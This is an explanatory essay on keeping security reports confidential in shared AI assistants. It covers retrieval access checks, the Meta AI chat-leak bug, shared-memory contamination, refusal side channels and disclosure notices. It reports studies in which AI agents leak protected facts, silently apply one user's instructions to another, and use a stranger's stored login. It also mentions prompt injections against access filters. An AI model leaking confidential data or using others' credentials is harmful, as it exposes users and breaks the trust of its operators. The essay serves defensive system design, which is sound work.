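Many assistants search a company's documents before they answer, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. In *Securing the Agent*, Arceo and Narsing (2026) tested this method on 300 invented documents belonging to finance, engineering and legal teams. They ran 300 searches in which a member of one team asked about another team's documents. Without an access check, 98% to 100% of the searches returned something the person had no right to see, and with the check, none did.

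The first result isn't surprising, because the searches were aimed at forbidden documents and the system ranked documents only by relevance. The second follows from the design, as long as the login system and the ownership labels are correct. The check also withstood 90 prompt injections, such as requests falsely presented as coming from someone in another role. It added about 19 milliseconds to a search, so speed is a poor reason to leave it out.

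The server has to apply the filter, because a customer could modify their own app to skip it. The server should also filter during the search rather than afterwards. In one of Arceo and Narsing's tests, the system fetched the closest passages from everyone's documents and then discarded the forbidden ones. This was safe, and with 100 passages it still found everything relevant. With 50,000, it found only 0.2% of what it should have, because nearly all the passages it fetched came from other people's documents. An operator whose search fails like this may be tempted to switch the filter off.

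A filtered search also doesn't protect a record that someone can fetch directly. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) describes a memory service that divided each organisation's AI agents into groups. Searches were supposed to respect the groups, but about 44% of attempts to find another group's record still succeeded. When an agent fetched a record by its identifier, the code checked only that the record belonged to the same organisation, not the same group. At the shop, a check like that would block other shops' customers but let any of the shop's own customers fetch the record.

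### The Meta AI bug

Meta's chatbot had almost the same flaw as the shop's website. Security researcher Sandeep Hodkasia was looking at the network traffic Meta AI produced when a logged-in user edited an earlier prompt. According to the Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Meta fixes bug that leaked AI chats*, each edit created new identifiers for the prompt and the answer. When Hodkasia changed an identifier, Meta's servers returned another user's prompt and answer.

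The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1172* records that the identifiers were guessable and that the servers didn't properly check whether the person was authorised. Hodkasia reported the bug on 26 December 2024, and Meta paid a $10,000 bounty. TechRadar's *Meta patches worrying security bug which could have exposed user AI prompts* dates the fix to late January 2025. Meta found no evidence that anyone had exploited the bug maliciously.

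The reliable fix is to check, on every request, that the conversation belongs to the person asking for it. Identifiers that are harder to guess would have made the bug harder to exploit, but identifiers often turn up in links, logs and screenshots. Anyone who had described an unfixed exploit to Meta AI was relying on the ownership check, and no account setting could have replaced it.

Mix-ups can also occur deeper in the serving system, without anyone altering a request. *The Privacy Boundary No One Tests* (2026), a blog post on tianpan.co, describes a ChatGPT failure from 2023. The service reused its connections to a data store. If a user cancelled a request at the wrong moment, part of the reply stayed in the connection, and the next user to get that connection received it. For nine hours this exposed names, billing addresses and the last four digits of payment cards.

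Discarding a connection after a cancelled request prevents this mix-up. The server can also label each reply with the account it is for and refuse to deliver it to any other. An operator that saves answers for reuse needs to keep accounts separate too, since a saved answer to "why is my link wrong?" might contain details from the first customer's chat. Attackers can sometimes infer what a shared cache holds from how quickly a service replies. The model can't detect any of these failures, so the Bugcrowd reviewers needed someone to examine more than the chat.

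### When shared memory gives the next user a wrong answer

Shared memory can cause harm even if it contains no secrets. *No Attacker Needed* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies instructions that are right for one user but wrong for the next. In one example, a user asks an assistant to count patients from "last year" and explains that they mean the past 12 months. The assistant saves this definition. When another user asks for last year's patients and means the calendar year, the assistant applies the first user's definition without saying so and gives the wrong number.

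Yang and colleagues wrote 34 such conventions for two GPT-4o assistants, one that queries hospital databases and one that works in a simulated Slack workspace. They paired each convention with up to three later tasks that the assistant could do correctly without it, and ran every pair three times. The convention changed the outcome in 57% to 71% of runs, depending on the dataset. The team designed the conventions to cause errors, so these figures don't estimate how often this happens in ordinary use.

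They also tried cleaning each conversation before saving it, using a language model to remove anything specific to one user:

| Dataset | Affected runs, no cleaning | Affected runs, with cleaning |
|---|---|---|
| Slack workspace | 57% | 6% |
| Hospital database eICU | 71% | 33% |
| Hospital database MIMIC-III | 60% | 41% |

Cleaning worked well on Slack, where the shared memory held only conversation. The hospital assistant also saved the code it had written, and the convention survived in that code after the model removed it from the text. An exploit could survive in the same way if a shop deletes the sentence about changing the order number but keeps the customer's example links, because the links still contain the method.

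The cleaning model also had instructions to keep facts and the steps that solve a task. "Changing the number opens another order" is a fact, so a filter built to remove personal habits might well leave it in.

A shared convention can even create a vulnerability. A programmer might tell the company's assistant to skip the ownership check on a test website, and the assistant could later leave that check out of a colleague's live website.

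### Why an instruction to keep the secret is weaker

If the note never enters a customer's prompt, the chatbot can't repeat it, however the customer phrases the question. The shop could instead leave the note in the shared store and instruct the chatbot, "Never tell customers about unfixed security problems." That would probably work most of the time, but it has to work in every conversation. If the instruction fails in 1% of the chats in which the note comes up, and there are 200 such chats before the shop repairs its website, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87%.

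Customers can also learn something about the secret from an answer that doesn't state it. If someone asks whether the problem is in the link or the password page, and the assistant refuses to answer only about the link, they can guess that the problem is there.

So, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Credential Is It?*, compared an instruction with other protections, using login details instead of exploits. They built a shared store of 763 logins from 99 invented users of simulated apps. In their main setup, a search for a user's task returned another user's login for 84.7% of the apps the task needed. Across 54 versions of the store and search, that figure ranged from 28.9% to 99.6%, and only separating the store by user removed the problem.

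The models rarely used the wrong login, in at most 3 of 60 runs with ordinary notes. So and colleagues then set up a harder test, in which the memory replaced the user's own login for one app with a stranger's and worded it as the user's own record. All seven models used the stranger's account in at least 28 of 35 runs. For three of the models, So and colleagues also tried adding an instruction to use a stored login only if it belonged to the person asking:

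| Model | Runs using the stranger's account, no protection | With the instruction | With notes that named the owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Flash | 31 of 35 | 13 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 28 of 35 | 18 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 31 of 35 | 25 | 1 |

The notes in the last column also differed in format, but the names mattered by themselves. When So and colleagues kept everything else the same, naming the owner cut misuse from 92 of 305 runs to 1. But when the note named the wrong owner, misuse returned in up to 32 of 35 runs. So and colleagues therefore recommend using these labels in addition to separate storage, and taking the owner's name from the login.

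The low rate of misuse with ordinary notes is less reassuring for exploits. The assistant would have to use a stranger's login to cause harm, but it causes harm as soon as it mentions an exploit, which it might do if a curious customer asks.

Models also struggle to judge who may know what. In *PiSAs*, Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues (2026) tested assistants shared by several people in an organisation, and labelled each piece of information with the users who could legitimately see it. Better system design reduced leaks, but even state-of-the-art models couldn't reliably restrict information to those users.

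One result seems to favour trusting the model. *GateMem* (2026) tests shared assistants with 2,218 questions about 91 long, invented histories from hospitals, offices, schools and households. A relative might be allowed to know the time of a patient's appointment but not the test results. The overall score is

score = U × (1 − A) × (1 − F)

where *U* is the share of legitimate questions answered properly, *A* the share of access tests failed, and *F* the share of tests in which the assistant failed to forget something a user had deleted. A system with *U* at 0.9 and both failure rates at 0.1 would score about 0.73. No system did well on all three measures, but the best scores often came from putting the entire history in the prompt, secrets included.

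That method may suit a household, where permissions are subtle and change often, and a crude filter would block useful answers. The rule for report B is much simpler because only the security team needs the details. The shop can enforce it in ordinary code and has little to gain from the model's judgement.

### Group chats and shared workspaces

Separate storage for each user doesn't keep a report private when several people talk to an assistant together. Suppose the user in report A describes the crash to an assistant privately, then invites the same assistant into a channel with two colleagues. The memory belongs to the right user, but the colleagues would see anything the assistant brought up from it.

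Liu (2026), in *Authorization Before Context*, proposes a rule for this. Let *A* be the set of people who were present when the assistant learned something, and *V* the set of people who can see the conversation now. The application may put the information in the prompt only if *V* ⊆ *A*, which means that everyone present now was also present then. For report A the rule gives these results:

| Where the user described the crash | Who is present now | May the assistant use it? |
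|---|---|---|
| Private chat | The user | Yes |
| Private chat | The user and two colleagues | No |
| Channel with two colleagues | The user and one of those colleagues | Yes |
| Channel with two colleagues | The same three people and a new contractor | No |
| Either | The application can't tell who is present | No |

In the last case, the assistant may use only public information. Liu tested the rule in 79 invented scenarios, and no forbidden fact entered a prompt. Since the rule is a fixed comparison of two lists, the test mostly shows that the software applied it correctly. The rule depends on the chat platform to report who is present. It can also block too much. If the user has told both colleagues about the crash separately, the assistant still can't mention it when all three meet.

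The rule also covers only what the assistant retrieves. If the channel lets new members scroll back through old messages, the contractor can read the report without asking the assistant.

Files in a shared workspace add another risk, because an assistant may open them while doing something else. *Who Remembers What?* (2026) tests for this by planting private facts in files with dull names, such as a half-completed loan application called "form.txt". The test records whether the assistant opens the file and whether the facts end up in another user's memory. The user in report A could easily leave "crash.txt" in a team's project folder, so an embargoed file should go in a folder that the team's assistant can't open.

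### Share links and copied tickets

The person who reports a flaw can also publish it by accident. In June 2025 Malwarebytes, a security company, reported that the Meta AI app was showing users' "shared" conversations in a public feed called Discover. Malwarebytes' *Meta AI chatbot bug could have allowed anyone to see private conversations* (2025) notes that Meta didn't consider this a bug, although many people hadn't realised others could see their chats. Hodkasia found a separate problem, which exposed conversations that nobody had shared.

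The user in report A might find it convenient to send the maintainers a share link to the whole conversation. The assistant should suggest sending a written report through the maintainers' private channel instead because, depending on the service, anyone who obtains the link may be able to open it. The conversation probably contains the crash file's details along with everything else the user typed.

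Staff can widen access too. The shop's ticket about report B may be visible to only four people, but one of them might paste it into a weekly summary for all sixty employees. If the chatbot searches those summaries, the exploit can reappear in customers' chats. *Always-On Agents* (2026) gives a sound rule for such copies: a shared write must "narrow or preserve scope, never silently widen it". A summary that draws on several tickets should therefore be visible only to people who may read all of them. If the shop wants everyone to see the summary, the security team can write a version stating only that the order page is under repair.

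Automatic summaries make this harder because they often don't record which sentence came from which source. Liu's system lets only the assistant's owner see such summaries.

### What shared memory is worth

Operators pool memory because it helps. Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Others, Acting for You*, built a system called ShareMem, in which assistants share what they have learned about doing a task but look up personal preferences only in the current user's own memory. They compared it with assistants that learned from one user alone, using four models:

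| Test | Gain from sharing, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Choosing the right step on a website | 2.4 to 4.1 |
| Completing personalised tasks, such as arranging a delivery | 1.3 to 2.5 |
| Following a user's coding rules | 0.2 to 2.9 |

Sharing helped most when the user had little relevant experience of their own. Hu and colleagues also tested a version that could see other users' preferences. With every model, it completed fewer of the personalised tasks on average. So an operator can get the benefit of sharing without pooling everything.

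But a rule that shares procedures and withholds preferences would treat an exploit as something to share. "To open an order, change the number in the link" looks exactly like a reusable procedure. Hu and colleagues measured how well the assistants did their tasks, so their results don't show whether ShareMem would keep such a note out of the shared pool.

For the shop, a gain of a few percentage points isn't worth the risk of giving an exploit to every customer. The shop can get much of the same benefit from a list of known issues that its staff write and approve. Pooled memory is easier to justify for a programming team whose members can all read the same code, because they have more to gain from it and less to keep from one another, but embargoed reports must still stay out of it.

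### Testing the separation and cleaning up after a leak

An operator can use two accounts to test whether users' sessions are kept separate. A tester uses the first account to report an invented, harmless flaw with an unusual detail, such as a page that turns purple when someone searches for "heron". From the second account, the tester asks about strange colours, requests the first account's conversation by its identifier, and joins a group chat with the first account.

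The tester should inspect the prompts, tool requests and saved notes as well as the chatbot's replies. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) tested systems of several AI agents working together in 1,000 scenarios, and found that checking only the final output missed 41.7% of the privacy violations, because agents also passed private data to each other in messages. The access check has failed if the heron appears in the second account's prompt, even if it doesn't appear in the reply.

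If a real report has leaked, the shop should first repair the order page, so that any remaining copies are far less useful. Deleting the note may not be enough. *FORGETMENOT* (2026) audited five commercial AI agents, with 732 conversations for each, and all five still revealed some information after the user had deleted it. The shop should therefore also remove the report from its search index, saved answers and summaries, then repeat the questions that exposed it.

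## Answering another user who asks about the same flaw

Suppose the maintainers of the library in report A are still working on a fix when a second user asks the same assistant, "Is it safe to open strangers' pictures with this library?" The answer could come from three sources:

| Source | In report A | Does using it break a confidence? |
|---|---|---|
| Public information | The library's published vulnerabilities and updates | No |
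| The model's own analysis | The missing length check, which the model notices by reading the source code | No |
| The private report | The first user's crash file and explanation | Yes |

If the assistant finds that the check is missing by reading public source code, the second user learns only what they would have learned without the first user's report. The assistant should still decline to turn the flaw into a takeover, as it did for the first user.

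A model with the report in its context can't reliably separate what it learned from the report from what it worked out itself. The report identifies the line to examine, so the model's "own" analysis will go straight to that line. The analysis has to run in a session that has never contained the report.

### Contextual integrity

Helen Nissenbaum's theory of *contextual integrity* (2004) explains why information that is fine to share with the maintainers can be wrong to share with the second user. Under the theory, a flow of information is appropriate if it follows the norms of the setting the information came from. Those norms depend on whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what type of information it is, and the conditions under which it is shared.

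In report B, a customer tells the shop how to open other people's orders, expecting the shop to fix its website. If the chatbot repeats this to another customer, it gives the same information to a different recipient for a different purpose. *Capable but Careless* (2026) explains that passing on sensitive text is a violation only if it breaches the setting's norms. Siu, He and colleagues (2026) similarly note in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* that the same disclosure can be proper customer service or a privacy violation, depending on who is allowed to see the information.

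Nissenbaum's theory is about personal information, so applying it to exploits is a stretch, but coordinated disclosure has norms of the same kind. Norms can also conflict, which is a harder problem. The first customer expects the shop to keep the method private, while the others expect to be told if strangers can read their orders, and someone still has to decide how to satisfy both.

### Non-interference

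Computer security has a stricter idea that an operator can use as a test. Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, defined *non-interference*: one group of users doesn't interfere with another if nothing the first group does affects what the second group can see. Let *w* be the sequence of everything that users do, and let *p*(*w*) be the same sequence with the first group's actions removed. For every possible *w*, a user in the second group must then get the same result:

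output after w = output after p(w)

At the shop, *w* might contain the first customer's report at 14:02 and another customer's question at 15:10. Deleting the report from *w* should not change the answer at 15:10. A language model can answer the same question differently each time, so for an assistant it makes more sense to compare probabilities. Every possible answer, including a refusal, should be as likely with the report as without it.

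An operator could ask a question 1,000 times with an invented report in the system and 1,000 times without. That would usually reveal a rise in refusals from 5% to 8%, but it could miss a smaller rise or one that only an unusual question triggers. The system's design can give more assurance. Rushby (1992) proved in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies* that checking each step a system takes is enough to show that one user's actions don't affect what another sees. Here, saving the report must not change anything that a customer's session can read, and what the customer sees must depend only on what that session can read. Rushby's proof covers machines that always respond to the same input in the same way, but the design advice still applies to a chatbot.

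Goguen and Meseguer give the example of a user who must not be affected by what other people do to a file. If the file didn't exist at the start, the system always shows it as missing to that user, even after somebody creates it. An assistant shouldn't do the same, because "the shop has no security problems" would be false. It could instead say, "I can't see the shop's security reports, so I can't tell you whether there are any." This answer is true and stays the same whether or not a report exists.

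Their definition doesn't cover what people can infer from information they are allowed to have, such as a published patch.

### How a refusal can reveal a flaw

Suppose an assistant refuses 5% of questions about a library's security when it holds no private report, and 95% when it does. An attacker thinks there is a 1% chance that a particular library has a secret flaw, asks about that library's security and gets a refusal.

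Imagine 10,000 libraries like this one. In 100 of them there is a secret flaw, and the assistant refuses 95 of the 100 questions. It also refuses 495 of the 9,900 questions about the others. That makes 590 refusals, of which 95 concern a library with a secret flaw:

P(flaw | refusal) = (0.95 × 0.01) / (0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99) = 0.0095 / 0.059 ≈ 16%

One refusal has therefore raised the attacker's suspicion from 1% to about 16%. A second would raise it to about 78%, assuming the refusals are independent apart from the effect of the report. An ordinary answer instead of the first refusal would have lowered it from 1% to about 0.05%. After a refusal, the attacker still doesn't know what the flaw is, but knows which library to examine more closely.

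Some real models behave like this. Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini (2026), in *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets*, gave three models a secret and compared their refusals over 20 trials per condition. None refused a harmless request unrelated to the secret. When the request touched on the secret, one model refused 40% of the time, another refused 50%, and the third never refused.

Database designers met the same problem long ago. Suppose a database holds three people's salaries, has already revealed that they add up to 15, and refuses any question whose answer would expose somebody's salary. A user asks for the highest salary and is refused. If the highest were 7, the database would have answered, because the number wouldn't show whose salary it was. Only a highest salary of 5 would expose anyone, because all three would then have to be 5. The user can therefore work out all three salaries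 from the refusal.

*Simulatable auditing* (Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim, 2005) proposes a way to refuse questions without leaking information about hidden data. The system decides whether to refuse using only the new question and what the user has already asked and learned. The user could have predicted the refusal, so they learn nothing new from it. An assistant can follow the same principle by basing refusals on the request and public information, never on the private report.

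### Comparing the remedies

The table applies the calculation to several ways of handling the report. The 5%, 20% and 95% are illustrations.

| Remedy | Refusals without a report | Refusals with a report | Suspicion after one refusal | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse questions that touch on the report | 5% | 95% | 16% | The refusal points to the flaw |
| Do the same, but less often | 5% | 20% | 4% | Suspicion grows with each refusal, and more answers give the flaw away |
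| Refuse every question about software security | 100% | 100% | 1% | Defenders get no help |
| Refuse the same dangerous requests for all software | 5% | 5% | 1% | The report can still influence the other answers |
| Keep the report out of reach | 5% | 5% | 1% | The operator has to maintain the separation |

A uniform rule must cover every library all the time, because if the developer starts refusing questions about one library on the day a report arrives, the change hints that the library has a flaw. Filtering embargoed details out of answers also reveals too much, because a gap in an otherwise complete security review shows where to look. The filter would also stop the assistant from telling users about a flaw it had found by itself.

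Even with a uniform rule, the report may affect what a model writes if the model can see it. Holtzman and West (2026), in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, gave models a secret word, told them not to hint at it, and asked for a short story. The word never appeared, but a second model, asked which of two stories went with a given word, was right up to 79% of the time with some models, compared with 50% by chance. When told to avoid every association with the word, most models avoided it so strongly that the second model usually picked the wrong story, which also reveals information about the word. Short jokes leaked nothing, so a brief support reply may well leak less than a story.

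Stronger instructions to keep a secret can make a model leak more of it. In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2026), eight models kept a secret number and refused every direct request for it. The team still recovered two-digit secrets perfectly from two models' ordinary answers, and 82% of four-digit secrets from Claude Opus 4.6. With Opus, the team guessed only 5% of the digits correctly, no better than chance, when the instruction to keep the secret was terse, but 64% when it was long and emphatic. They think the model avoids the protected number, and that this avoidance leaves a pattern. Two of the eight models didn't leak secrets of four digits or more.

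An exploit is harder to recover this way than a number of known length. But a chatbot strictly ordered never to discuss the order link might avoid mentioning links even when a customer needs one, and a curious customer could notice the omission.

Keeping the report out of reach avoids all of this. *HEAMS* (2026) measured the effect on an assistant's memory in 729 tasks, each with some facts the assistant could use and others it shouldn't reveal:

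| Setup | Forbidden facts revealed | Helpful answers |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 1.2% | 33.9% |
| All memories in the prompt | 50.8% | 94.7% |
| Memory consulted only when the task needs it | 16.7% | 70.1% |

The assistant was much less helpful without memory because the tasks depended on remembered facts. The second user's question doesn't depend on the first user's report, so removing the report should barely affect how helpful the assistant is.

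### Tests of contextual privacy

An operator might prefer to give the model the report and trust it to judge whom to tell. Researchers have tested this kind of judgement with *contextual privacy benchmarks*, in which a model must complete a task while withholding facts that don't belong in that setting. These benchmarks mostly use personal information, so they are indirect evidence of how a model would handle exploits.

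The largest recent test, *AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026), gave 12 agents 936 office tasks, such as updating a manager about a job applicant without revealing the applicant's background check. Each agent combined a model with a framework, the software that lets the model use tools. The table shows how often four of the agents revealed at least one protected fact.

| Agent | Leaked in a single run | Leaked at least once in five runs |
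|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | 32.5% | 46.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra in OpenClaw | 36.9% | 48.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 in OpenClaw | 43.6% | 58.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash in Google ADK | 94.4% | 98.2% |

These rates describe hard cases, because Guo and colleagues kept only tasks on which another agent had already leaked something. The best agent still leaked information on nearly a third of them. Every agent completed more than 93% of the tasks, so being good at the work didn't prevent leaks. The agents were better at protecting information that looks secret. On average, they leaked 17.1% of credit card details but 84.7% of personal preferences. "Changing the number opens another order" doesn't look like a credit card number, so an agent might well treat it as ordinary information.

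Other tests suggest why good judgement is hard to rely on:

- **Usefulness:** In *CI-Work* (2026), models broke privacy norms in 15.8% to 50.9% of workplace cases. Models that passed on more of the information a task needed also tended to leak more.
- **Knowledge without action:** *MPCI-Bench* (2026) found that models could recognise a privacy norm when asked about it and then break it while using tools. One model that did well on the questions still shared the image in over 90% of cases where it shouldn't have.
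- **Accumulation:** *It Takes Two* (2026) used CIMemories, a 2025 benchmark in which a model has to handle one person's memories across many tasks. After 48 tasks a small model had wrongly revealed about 26% of the protected facts at some point. Special training kept this below 5%.
- **Fine-tuning:** *Privacy Collapse* (2026) found that training a model to be more helpful can make it worse at judging which memories belong in a task. A shop that fine-tunes its own support chatbot should therefore repeat its privacy tests afterwards.

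Models can improve a lot with the special training, but even a 5% failure rate is high when a single leak exposes the secret. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) identifies a deeper weakness, which is that an attacker can try to influence the model's decision to release a secret if the model makes that decision while reading the attacker's messages. The paper therefore puts the final check outside the conversation.

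### Warning the people at risk

Secrecy can leave other users at risk. The second user in report A may be about to open a stranger's picture, and it seems wrong for a company to have information that could protect them and let its assistant say nothing.

Warning people about the flaw in individual chats is a poor way to protect them. If 100,000 people run the library and 50 of them ask the assistant about it, a warning in the chat could protect at most those 50. If one of the 50 is an attacker, it could also put the other 99,950 in more danger. People at risk have a good claim to a warning, but it should go to all of them at once, from someone who has checked the facts.

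Taken literally, non-interference would forbid even that, because the report would affect what other users see. Rushby discusses a similar problem with military secrets. Top-secret information must not flow directly to people with lower clearance, but it can reach them through a trusted "downgrader" that controls what they receive. The maintainers can act as the downgrader for report A, and the shop can for report B. Once either publishes a notice, its contents are public, and the assistant can repeat them to anyone who asks.

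What the notice should contain depends largely on whether anyone is attacking:

| | No known attacks | Attacks under way |
|---|---|---|
| Silence | Usually best while the vendor is making progress and the agreed deadline hasn't passed | Leaves users exposed to people who already have the exploit |
| Advice without details | Worth giving if it protects people well and reveals little | Usually best, as soon as the vendor has confirmed the attacks |
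| Full disclosure | Helps attackers more than users until there is a fix | Justified if defenders need the details to detect or block attacks |

Advice to users can give away where a flaw is. From "Don't open pictures from strangers with this library until further notice," attackers can infer that the flaw is in the code that reads pictures. If nobody is attacking yet, that hint could lead someone to start looking for the flaw, which the embargo was meant to prevent. If attacks have begun, at least some attackers already know about the flaw, so the hint does much less harm and the advice protects people immediately.

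Full disclosure is a harder choice even during an attack, because most potential attackers still don't have the exploit. In report A, a company that runs a mail server could use the details to block pictures with a colour count above 256. The maintainers could publish only the general advice and give that rule privately to companies that filter email. But if the attacks are widespread and many organisations need the rule, publishing it may be the only practical way to reach them.

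Even before a notice is published, the assistant can tell anyone who asks about any image library to install updates promptly and to open strangers' files in a program that can't access anything important. This advice is sensible whether or not a report exists, so it reveals nothing about one.

### The notice in report B

The shop should decide whether to notify its customers, because it can test the flaw, check its logs to see whose orders strangers opened, and contact everyone affected. The chatbot has only one customer's unverified report. If it warned other customers on that basis, anyone who wanted to hurt the shop could use the chatbot to scare customers away by reporting a made-up flaw.

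The order of events also matters. Users of the library can protect themselves by not opening strangers' pictures, but the shop's customers can do little to stop someone else from reading their orders. A warning while the page is still working would therefore protect hardly anyone and would encourage curious people to experiment with their links. The shop should switch off the page first. It could then publish this:

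> We've switched off our order pages while we fix a problem that may have let some customers see other people's orders. If we find that someone saw yours, we'll contact you and tell you what they could see. You can still phone us about an order.

The notice and the messages to affected customers don't need to mention the link. If the logs show that somebody opened thousands of orders in sequence, the shop should send those messages quickly, because a criminal could use the names and addresses to write convincing fake delivery notices.

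Before the notice appears, another customer may ask, "Why is my order link showing the wrong order?" This customer has found the flaw independently, so the chatbot should treat the question as a new report and open a ticket. It shouldn't say that somebody else has already reported the problem. The shop has to design the ticket tool to give every reporter a new ticket number and let staff merge the tickets later. If the tool returned "duplicate of ticket 4817", the chatbot might pass that on, and the customer would learn that the shop has a known, unfixed flaw.
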